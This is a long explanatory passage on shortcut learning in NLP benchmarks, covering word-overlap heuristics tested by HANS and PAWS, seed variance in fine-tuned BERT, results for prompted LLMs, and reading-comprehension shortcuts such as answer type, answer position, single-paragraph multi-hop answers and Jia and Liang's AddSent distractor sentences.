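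Feng and colleagues treat the extra word as an artefact because it looks useless to a human reader. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". In the full premise the boy is smiling at the camera, and children smile at cameras in the training captions too. One could call this a quirk of photo captions or a weak but reasonable inference about how people behave when someone takes their picture. In another example, the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the extra word, "train", is closer to ordinary evidence. The 15% therefore probably mixes artefacts with a small amount of legitimate information.

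The same caution applies to the four ties in Poliak and colleagues' table. They may mean that the hypotheses contain no usable cues, that the classifier had too few examples to learn them, or that the cues lie in the combination of the two sentences. Word overlap is a cue of this last kind, and a classifier that receives only one of the sentences cannot compute it. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model relying on overlap could also pass the swapping test almost perfectly, because two sentences drawn at random have few words in common.

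## Word overlap as a stand-in for entailment and paraphrase

Word overlap is the share of one sentence's words that also occur in the other. A hypothesis-only test misses this cue. In NLI, overlap predicts the label because shortening the premise is an easy way to write an entailed hypothesis, while contradictions and neutral hypotheses usually introduce new words. Crowdworkers could have written non-entailed hypotheses by reordering the premise's words, but they seldom did.

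In paraphrase data, word overlap is linked to the label because of how people collect the pairs. Most of QQP's non-duplicates are related questions, which share a topic but rarely all their words. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) counted about 1,000 QQP pairs with exactly the same words in both questions, and about 80% of these are paraphrases. A system that treats "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as the same request would lose almost no accuracy on QQP.

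### Three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe three heuristics that a model could learn from word overlap in NLI data. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails every hypothesis made only of its words, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails every unbroken string of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails every complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

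| Heuristic | Where it gives the right answer | Where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" |
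| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" |

Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so a model that follows the lexical overlap rule makes all three kinds of mistake.

In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. The lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, which is higher than BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI as a whole. Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by treating negation as an exception. That leaves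 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 training pairs, as evidence against the heuristic.

### How HANS tests for them

McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models follow these rules. They wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the hypothesis follows from the premise and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. One template puts a noun phrase between the subject and its verb, giving the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran".

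HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Its verbs all occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction. If a model answers "neutral" or "contradiction", the answer counts as non-entailment.

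A model that follows the heuristics gets every entailed example right and every other example wrong. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as chance, so the scores are informative only when split by label. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI: the Decomposable Attention model (DA), which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes the words in sequence; SPINN, which combines them according to a parse tree; and BERT.

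| Model | MNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

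The two halves of HANS use the same vocabulary and equally artificial sentences, so unfamiliar text alone can't explain why the models did so much worse on the non-entailed half. BERT got few of those examples right. It was correct on 39% of those with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that simply swapped subject and object.

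Some of the sentences are hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers scored about the same on entailed examples (75%) as on the others (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided scores.

### One hundred copies of the same model

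The BERT scores above depend partly on luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

On MNLI's matched development set, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On the non-entailed lexical overlap examples in HANS, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

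McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different states that fit the MNLI data equally well. If so, small random differences in training determine which state each copy of the model reaches, and MNLI accuracy can't be used to distinguish the copies.

A single run can therefore support some claims about BERT but not others. The earlier score of 0% on subject-object swaps suggested that BERT trained on MNLI cannot tell who did what to whom, but many of the 100 copies showed otherwise. Other failures were consistent across the copies. None got more than 4% right on non-entailed passives (for example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers"), or more than 14% on non-entailed subsequence examples.

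Chance affects comparisons between methods even more. With a standard deviation of 12 points per run, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two such runs differ by more than 17 points about a third of the time. A researcher who trains one ordinary model and one modified model could easily see a gain of that size from a change that has no effect. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores falls to about 5 points.

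The problem is still present in recent work. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinary BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, with a spread of 0.2 points, and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples, with a spread of 9.8. Its method for reducing shortcuts raised the second score to 54.3% over three runs, but the spread grew to 18.9 points. (A later section covers such methods.)

The study of 100 runs also helps address a weakness in HANS. Every HANS pair has full word overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence would get the same scores as one that follows the overlap rule. But the 100 copies of the model also made overlap errors on ordinary MNLI text. In one pair, a man leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, while the hypothesis swaps the two horses. All 100 copies got it wrong. McCoy and colleagues give several such examples but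 don't count them, so they are only supporting evidence for the HANS result.

### PAWS and paraphrases with the same words

The corresponding challenge set for paraphrase is PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). Zhang and colleagues made its pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences.

The first method, word swapping, uses a program that tags each word or name by type, so that "New York" and "Florida" both count as locations, and then refills each position with a word or name of the same type from the same sentence. A language model scores the candidates for fluency, and the program keeps the best one if it scores nearly as well as the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable candidate. People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The experiments used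 only pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

Swapping mostly produces non-paraphrases, which make up 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs. Used alone, it would have created a new artefact, because scrambled word order would have predicted that a pair was not a paraphrase. To balance the Wikipedia data, Zhang and colleagues also used back-translation, translating sentences into German and back. They selected results that kept nearly all the words, favouring those in a different order. Raters judged 94.9% of these pairs to be paraphrases. The translation system handled Quora questions poorly, so the Quora part contains only swapped pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

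The scores below are for the Quora part. The last column shows the effect of adding its 11,988 training pairs to the QQP training set.

| Model | QQP, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| DA | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

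The pure overlap rule would call every PAWS pair a paraphrase and score about 31%, which is about how well BERT did before the extra training. ESIM and DA gained around 30 points from the PAWS data but stayed below the roughly 69% that a system would score by never answering "paraphrase", so they may have learned little more than to answer "no" more often. DIIN and BERT clearly learned something about word order, and BERT's accuracy on QQP remained at 90.5%.

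Some of what the models learned carried over to other text. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. DIIN scored 46.0% on the Wikipedia pairs after training on QQP alone, 70.5% after training on QQP and the Quora PAWS pairs, and 92.9% after training on QQP and Wikipedia PAWS pairs.

PAWS covers only one way the overlap rule can fail. A model can also miss a paraphrase because the two sentences share few words, so *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collected paraphrases with as little word overlap as possible.

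### Too few counterexamples or a preference in the model

A model may follow the overlap rule because the training data contain few counterexamples, or because it tends to learn simple rules even when the data contain evidence against them. McCoy and colleagues tested the first explanation by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size. BERT then scored about 100% in all six HANS categories, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT can therefore represent the difference between subject and object well enough for this task, but it did not learn to use that difference reliably from MNLI alone.

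The added examples came from the same 30 templates as the test, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates held back from training. On non-entailed examples with a relative clause after the subject, BERT's score rose from 1% to 93% without any training on that template. But when either the entailed or the non-entailed passives were held back, BERT got all of the held-back ones wrong. It seems to have learned a new shortcut, giving every passive the label of the passives it had been trained on. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, the added data raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

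In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) removed counterexamples instead of adding them, deleting MNLI's non-entailed training pairs in order of word overlap, highest first. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most pre-trained models scored near chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random pairs had no such effect. This difference also makes it less likely that the models simply answer "entailment" to odd sentences, because the deleted pairs were chosen for their high overlap.

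Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models do better on HANS because they generalise from a few counterexamples, and that they don't extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. They deleted 6.4% of MNLI, about 25,000 pairs, but by their count only 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI have full word overlap. (The earlier count of 261 probably used stricter word matching.) Most of the deleted pairs therefore had only partial overlap, and the models must have been learning from those as well.

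Other results from the same study are evidence that the model has a preference. The table shows averages over five runs, and every model was fine-tuned on the same MNLI or QQP data.

| Model | HANS | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

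RoBERTa-large learned much more than BERT-base from the same counterexamples in MNLI. Longer training also helped BERT, whose accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, even though its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three. McCoy and colleagues stopped after three passes in their study of 100 runs, so the low HANS scores they reported partly reflect short training.

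On PAWS, larger models and more pre-training made little difference. QQP contains only 247 non-paraphrases with identical words, and the pattern in PAWS is harder to learn than the one in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and unlike those in HANS, they don't come from a small set of templates.

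Even so, the few counterexamples in QQP affect how well a model does on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, its PAWS score rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. Deleting 228 high-overlap non-paraphrases from QQP, less than 0.1% of its training set, lowered the score to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP stayed at 91.3% in both cases. Always answering "no" would score about 69% on PAWS, far above all these results, so the extra training data did not solve the problem.

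The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, because the number of counterexamples needed depends on the model. The preference is easiest to observe when the data contain no counterexamples. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on sums with two input numbers, where the answer always equalled both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. They then tested it on inputs such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule in 65.3% of cases and the second in 34.7%. Nothing in the training answers favoured either rule, so the imbalance must come from the model, the format of the inputs or chance. In practice, more counterexamples help a great deal for MNLI and BERT, provided they are varied enough not to introduce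 a new shortcut.

### Large language models

Prompted LLMs show the overlap pattern much less uniformly than fine-tuned encoders. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight LLMs on samples from HANS. Each cell below gives accuracy on entailed examples, then on non-entailed examples. "Three examples" means the prompt also contained three randomly chosen, labelled MNLI pairs.

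| Model and prompt | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6% | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 76.2% | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 49.4% | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 57.7% | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% |
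| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 57.8% | 100.0% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 99.6% / 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, three examples | 35.6% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

GPT-4 correctly handled reordered words, which BERT almost always got wrong, but it still wrongly judged about a quarter of the misleading subsequences to be entailed. The two models had similar accuracy on MNLI, so scores on this standard benchmark do not reveal the difference.

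LLaMA2-Chat-70B behaved like the encoders of 2019 once the prompt contained examples. It is very unlikely to have learned the rule from them, because fewer than 1% of MNLI pairs have full overlap and three random pairs would rarely include one. The examples more likely brought out a tendency the model already had. ChatGLM3-6B has the most extreme scores, but they are poor evidence of an overlap heuristic. Its 35.6% accuracy on a balanced three-label sample of MNLI is barely above chance, and it may have answered "entailment" to nearly everything. Mistral-7B leaned towards non-entailment instead.

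Yuan and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step reduces its reliance on shortcuts. For GPT-4, however, this prompting raised accuracy on non-entailed constituent examples from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered it on non-entailed subsequence examples from 73.5% to 61.3%.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the LLMs of 2026. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) gives indirect evidence that overlap still has some effect. It found that LLMs tended to do worse on NLI pairs containing metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words. The harder pairs also tended to be longer, so overlap may not be the cause.

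*PARAPHRASUS* (2024) reports that LLMs did poorly on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, while models trained for that test did well. On other sentence pairs, however, the LLMs' judgements were more sensible, and the trained models labelled many pairs with different meanings as paraphrases. A high PAWS score after training on PAWS is therefore good evidence that a model can use word order, but it doesn't establish that the model can recognise paraphrases in general.

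## How reading comprehension questions can be answered without comprehension

Word overlap is also a shortcut in reading comprehension, where a model can look for the answer in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. A model can also pick a phrase of the right type (a person for "who", a date for "when"), rely on where answers usually occur in a passage, or use a single paragraph to answer a question meant to require two. Readers can try all four shortcuts on the invented passage below.

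> The Harwick lighthouse stands at the mouth of the River Ennel. Clara Voss designed it, and it opened in 1874. In 1903 a storm damaged the lamp.
>
> Clara Voss grew up in Tornby. She trained as a clockmaker before she took up building.

| Shortcut | Question | How it finds the right answer | Added text that makes it unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer type | Who drew up the plans for the lighthouse? | "Who" asks for a person, and the passage names only Clara Voss | "Peter Lund was the first keeper." |
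| Word overlap | When did a storm damage the Harwick lamp? | The passage has two dates, but only the sentence with 1903 mentions a storm, damage and a lamp | "In 1921 a storm damaged the Tornby lamp." |
| Answer position | Where is the lighthouse? | The first sentence contains a location | A new first sentence: "Ships sail from Tornby to Skarra." |
| One paragraph | Where did the designer of the Harwick lighthouse grow up? | Only the second paragraph mentions where anyone grew up | A third paragraph: "Peter Lund grew up in Skarra." |

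None of the additions changes a correct answer, so a careful reader would still get all four questions right. On the original passage, the shortcuts give the same answers to the four questions as careful reading does. They differ on a question such as "Who damaged the lamp?", where the type rule still gives Clara Voss.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a SQuAD question that can be answered without comprehension: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, November 2014. BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), a neural network widely used before BERT, gave this answer even when the question was cut to the word "When".

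### Questions written with the passage in view

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote questions about paragraphs they had in front of them. Someone looking at "In 1903 a storm damaged the lamp" can make a question by replacing the date with "when" and keeping most of the other words. Someone who asks a question without having read the text can't copy its wording, so the question will usually share fewer words with the answer sentence.

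Sugawara and colleagues provide figures for checking this explanation. For each question, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, ignoring common function words and word endings, and checked whether that sentence contained the answer.

| Dataset | What the question writers worked from | Sentences per passage | Answer in the most similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | the passage | 5.2 | 76.3% |
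| NarrativeQA | the plot summary that serves as the passage | 27.6 | 52.6% |
| NewsQA | a headline or short summary of the article | 30.3 | 46.3% |
| TriviaQA | no passage (quiz questions) | 28.5 | 20.5% |
| MS MARCO | no passage (search queries) | 31.5 | 18.6% |

SQuAD's high figure is partly due to its short passages, since a sentence picked at random would be the right one about a fifth of the time. The other four datasets have passages similar in length to one another, so comparing them is fairer. Among these four, the most similar sentence contained the answer more than twice as often when the writers had read the passage or a summary of it. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differ in genre and answer format, and the TriviaQA figure covers only 430 questions.

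Overlap between the question and the passage affects how well models do. BiDAF's F1 on SQuAD was 80.6% when the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer and 66.4% when it did not. On RACE, a dataset of exam questions, only 23.2% of answers were in the most similar sentence, and a comparable model did slightly worse on those questions than on the rest.

### Simple models and missing inputs

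Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, studied two datasets that DeepMind researchers had made from news articles and the bullet points summarising them. Each question is a bullet point with one name removed, and the model has to choose the missing name from those in the article. The DeepMind team replaced all names with numbered markers so that a model could not answer from what it already knew about the people involved.

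Chen and colleagues built a classifier that scores each candidate name using eight types of simple feature, including how often the name occurs in the article, how early it first occurs, and whether the words next to it match the words next to the gap in the question. The classifier reached 67.9% on the CNN test set, slightly above the 66.8% of the best previous single system, a neural network. Removing the word-matching feature caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 67.1% to 60.5% on the development set.

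Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 fill-in-the-gap questions from the CNN dataset. In 13, the words around the gap appeared almost unchanged in the article. Another 41 paraphrased a single sentence, and 19 could be worked out from partial clues such as a few shared words. Only 2 required information from several sentences. The other 25 contained errors in the name markers or were too hard or ambiguous for a person to answer with confidence.

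The questions therefore required little reasoning across sentences, but they required some knowledge of language. Chen and colleagues' neural network answered 39 of the 41 paraphrase questions correctly, while the simple classifier answered 32. Recognising that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing is part of comprehension, so the network did more than match words on these questions.

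Partial-input tests, described earlier for NLI, have two versions in reading comprehension. A question-only model has to answer without a usable passage, and a passage-only model has to answer without a usable question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained both kinds on five datasets. For the passage-only models, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question. For the question-only models, they replaced the passage with an unrelated one or with random words that had the possible answers scattered among them.

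| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The words around the gap are often enough to guess a verb, which may be why the passage did not help. In Who-did-What, the missing item is a person's name, chosen from 3.5 candidates on average. Random guessing would score about 29%, but the passage-only model scored 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that such models memorise facts about particular people, since this dataset does not hide the names.

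The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks with short stories that a program generated from templates. Passage-only models were more than 50% accurate on 14 of the tasks. On one task, a question-only model scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full model. On another, a passage-only model beat the full model by 60% to 39%, partly because the full model was weak.

Kaushik and Lipton's results support the conclusion that models need both the question and the passage to do well on SQuAD and CNN, which is narrower than their own conclusion that SQuAD is "unusually carefully-designed" and CNN is the best of the fill-in-the-gap datasets they tested. As in NLI, a partial-input test misses shortcuts that combine the two texts, such as word matching and type matching. Chen and colleagues' classifier relied on matching words and scored 67.9% on CNN, while a question-only model scored 25.6%. For SQuAD,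 the test setup also makes a low question-only score almost inevitable, because the model has to find an exact stretch of text among random words.

Sugawara and colleagues kept the whole passage but shortened the question. BiDAF's F1 on SQuAD fell from 77.2% with the full question to 44.6% with its first four words, 25.0% with the first two, and 14.9% with only the first. Type matching alone therefore explains a modest part of the SQuAD score. The researchers also read a sample of SQuAD questions and found that only a minority had a single possible answer in the passage, so type matching usually has to be combined with something else, such as overlap.

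Questions in the QAngaroo dataset are database entries with one item missing, such as a person's country of citizenship. BiDAF scored 49.3% with the full question and 47.5% with only its first word. That word names the relation, and the model seems to have used almost nothing else in the question.

Sugawara and colleagues combined the two tests to sort questions from 12 datasets into easy and hard. A question is hard if the model scored zero when given only the question's first two words, and if the sentence that overlaps most with the question does not contain the answer. In SQuAD, 15.7% of the questions are hard by this definition, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2%.

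As with SNLI's hard subset, part of this drop comes from the sorting itself. On MCTest, a set of children's stories with four answer options per question, the model scored 4.3% on the hard questions, where random guessing would score 25%. It did about equally well with full questions and with questions shortened to two words, so it was probably giving many of the same answers in both cases. Removing the questions it got right with two words would then leave mostly questions it also got wrong when given the full question.

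A manual check gives better evidence that the easy and hard questions differ. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 questions from each group in each dataset without knowing which group a question came from. In SQuAD, 59.1% of the valid easy questions could be answered by word matching, compared with 21.7% of the hard ones. Hard questions more often required background knowledge (47.8% against 22.7%). The same trends held in 10 of the 12 datasets, although 30 questions per group is a small sample.

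### Multi-hop questions answered from one paragraph

Multi-hop questions are meant to require facts from more than one place. In HotpotQA, crowdworkers based each question on two Wikipedia paragraphs, known as the gold paragraphs. In the standard version of the task, the model receives the gold paragraphs and eight distractors, which are paragraphs a search program chose for their similarity to the question.

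In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested a BERT model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. It processes the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer for each, and estimates how likely each paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model reached an F1 of 67.1% on the validation set, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time had 69.8% on the test set.

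One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to find the paragraph on the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then look up the bonobo's former name. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee".

People can also answer many of these questions without the full evidence. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which an entity links the two gold paragraphs. The students' F1 was 87.4% with all ten paragraphs and 82.1% when the researchers withheld the gold paragraph that did not contain the answer.

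To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. They judged that 27 required both gold paragraphs. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the distractors were weak, usually because no other paragraph contained an answer of the right type. Part of the question was redundant in 26. One of these asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder, so the description is unnecessary. The rest were 8 ordinary single-fact questions and 4 with wrong or ambiguous answers.

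The redundant questions are harder to describe as allowing a shortcut, because a reader who ignores the remark about shipbuilding and names the founder has answered correctly and for a good reason. Better distractors would not change this. The mistake is to claim that the question tests multi-hop reasoning. The weak distractors are a more typical artefact, since the type rule would fail if the ten paragraphs mentioned another animal.

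Min and colleagues tried to improve the distractors by choosing paragraphs that their model wrongly scored as likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1% to 46.8%, but rose to 60.1% after training on questions with distractors chosen the same way. The model may have learned to use other cues in the new distractors or to compare the question with a single paragraph more closely, neither of which would involve combining paragraphs.

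The single-paragraph model's result makes HotpotQA scores weak evidence that the multi-hop systems of the time used multi-hop reasoning, although, like a hypothesis-only score, it doesn't show how other models work. Only some kinds of question have this weakness. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on comparison questions such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", where the answer depends on two separate dates.

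### Answer position

A model that marks an answer span usually predicts the positions of its first and last words. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) suspected that such a model could learn the usual position of answers instead of their content. They trained BERT on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, about a third of the total.

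Ko and colleagues trained a model only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 on the normal development set was 37.5%, compared with 85.1% for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The first model scored 85.8% on questions with an answer in the first sentence but only 12.1% on the others. When Ko and colleagues kept the same questions but shuffled the sentences in the training passages, the overall F1 rose to 81.9%, so the failure came from the position of the answers.

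This is strong evidence that BERT can learn a position shortcut, but the training data were deliberately extreme. BERT showed no sign of the problem after training on all of SQuAD, scoring 88.7% on questions with an answer in the first sentence and 88.6% on the rest. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment as demonstrating position bias in SQuAD. More accurately, the full dataset has enough variety in answer position to prevent the bias.

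### Adding a distracting sentence

The tests so far show that shortcuts are available, but they give limited evidence about whether models trained on the full data use them. Jia and Liang (2017) tested this directly in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Their main method, AddSent, adds a sentence to the passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. A model that looks for matching words and a suitable answer type should pick its answer from the new sentence.

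1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program looks up a false answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had prepared one for each of 26 types, and the one for this question is "Central Park".
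3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others then remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.
5. The program adds one of the approved sentences to the end of the passage. It first tries each of them on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

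The original question is about ABC, so the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang tested AddSent on 1,000 development questions with 16 published models, 12 of which they had not used while designing the method. The mean F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. The two best models, both versions of Mnemonic Reader, scored about 46%.

Step 5 makes the test harsher than it first appears, because each model is scored on whichever of up to five sentences hurts its performance most. Jia and Liang also ran a variant called AddOneSent, which adds one approved sentence at random without consulting the model. The 16 scores they report for this variant average 46.6%, so about 10 points of the original drop came from choosing the worst sentence for each model.

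The same choice affected the results for people. Crowdworkers scored 92.6% on the original passages and 79.5% with AddSent, but the AddSent score counts the worst result from up to five groups, and any group can make an ordinary mistake. The fairest comparison is therefore AddOneSent, where people lost 3.4 points, scoring 89.2%, and the models lost nearly 29.

Jia and Liang also looked at questions that one of their four main models had answered correctly before the sentence was added and wrongly afterwards. In 96.6% of these cases, the model took its wrong answer from the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3%.

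Word overlap seems to explain much of the pattern. One model, an ensemble of BiDAF networks, was more likely to keep its correct answer when the question shared an exact phrase with the original passage. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes more of the overlap.

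Most attacks on image classifiers change an image so slightly that a person would not notice, yet the classifier wrongly changes its answer. Jia and Liang call this weakness oversensitivity. The closest equivalent for text is to paraphrase the question and check that the answer stays the same. AddSent instead tests for what they call overstability, where a model treats two sentences as equivalent although a small difference changes the meaning. For example, a model might treat a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution as if it were about ABC's domestic distribution because the wording is similar.

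A model can pass one test and fail the other. A model that used only the type of answer requested would give the same answers if someone rewrote the rest of the question, despite very little comprehension. The two weaknesses can also occur together. Ho and colleagues list several studies in which reading comprehension models did worse after researchers replaced words in the question with synonyms or paraphrased it.

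AddSent is a limited measure of how models perform on ordinary text. It adds a sentence to the end of a paragraph that has little to do with the rest, and few encyclopaedia articles would contain a sentence like the one that names Central Park as an NBC division. The models had also trained on data in which a sentence that closely matched the question nearly always contained the answer.

Training on adversarial examples helped less than it first seemed to. When Jia and Liang added sentences from the first three steps of AddSent to BiDAF's training data, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then changed the list of false answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage, and the retrained model scored only 39.2%. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the false answers it saw in training. BERT learned a similar shortcut from HANS examples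 added to its training data.

### Why models learn the shortcut first

SQuAD contains many questions that word matching can't solve, so training on it somewhat rewards a model for learning more than that shortcut. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, studied how the mix of questions affects what a model learns. They built two datasets from SQuAD, in which each item has a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. They made the paraphrases by translating text from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English.

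The first dataset, QWM-Para, covers the shortcut of matching the question word. Its questions begin with "who", "when" or "where" and are paraphrased to share few words with the answer sentence. In the challenging version, the passage contains at least one phrase besides the answer that fits the question word. Lai and colleagues made the shortcut version by removing the sentences with those other phrases, leaving one candidate. For a question asking who received a title as the most influential music girl, the challenging passage mentions both Beyoncé and Lisa, while the shortcut passage mentions only Beyoncé.

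The second dataset, SpM-Para, covers simple word matching. The challenging version contains only a paraphrase of the answer sentence. The shortcut version also contains the original sentence, which shares at least 75% of the question's content words. The researchers shuffled the sentences so that their position would not reveal the answer.

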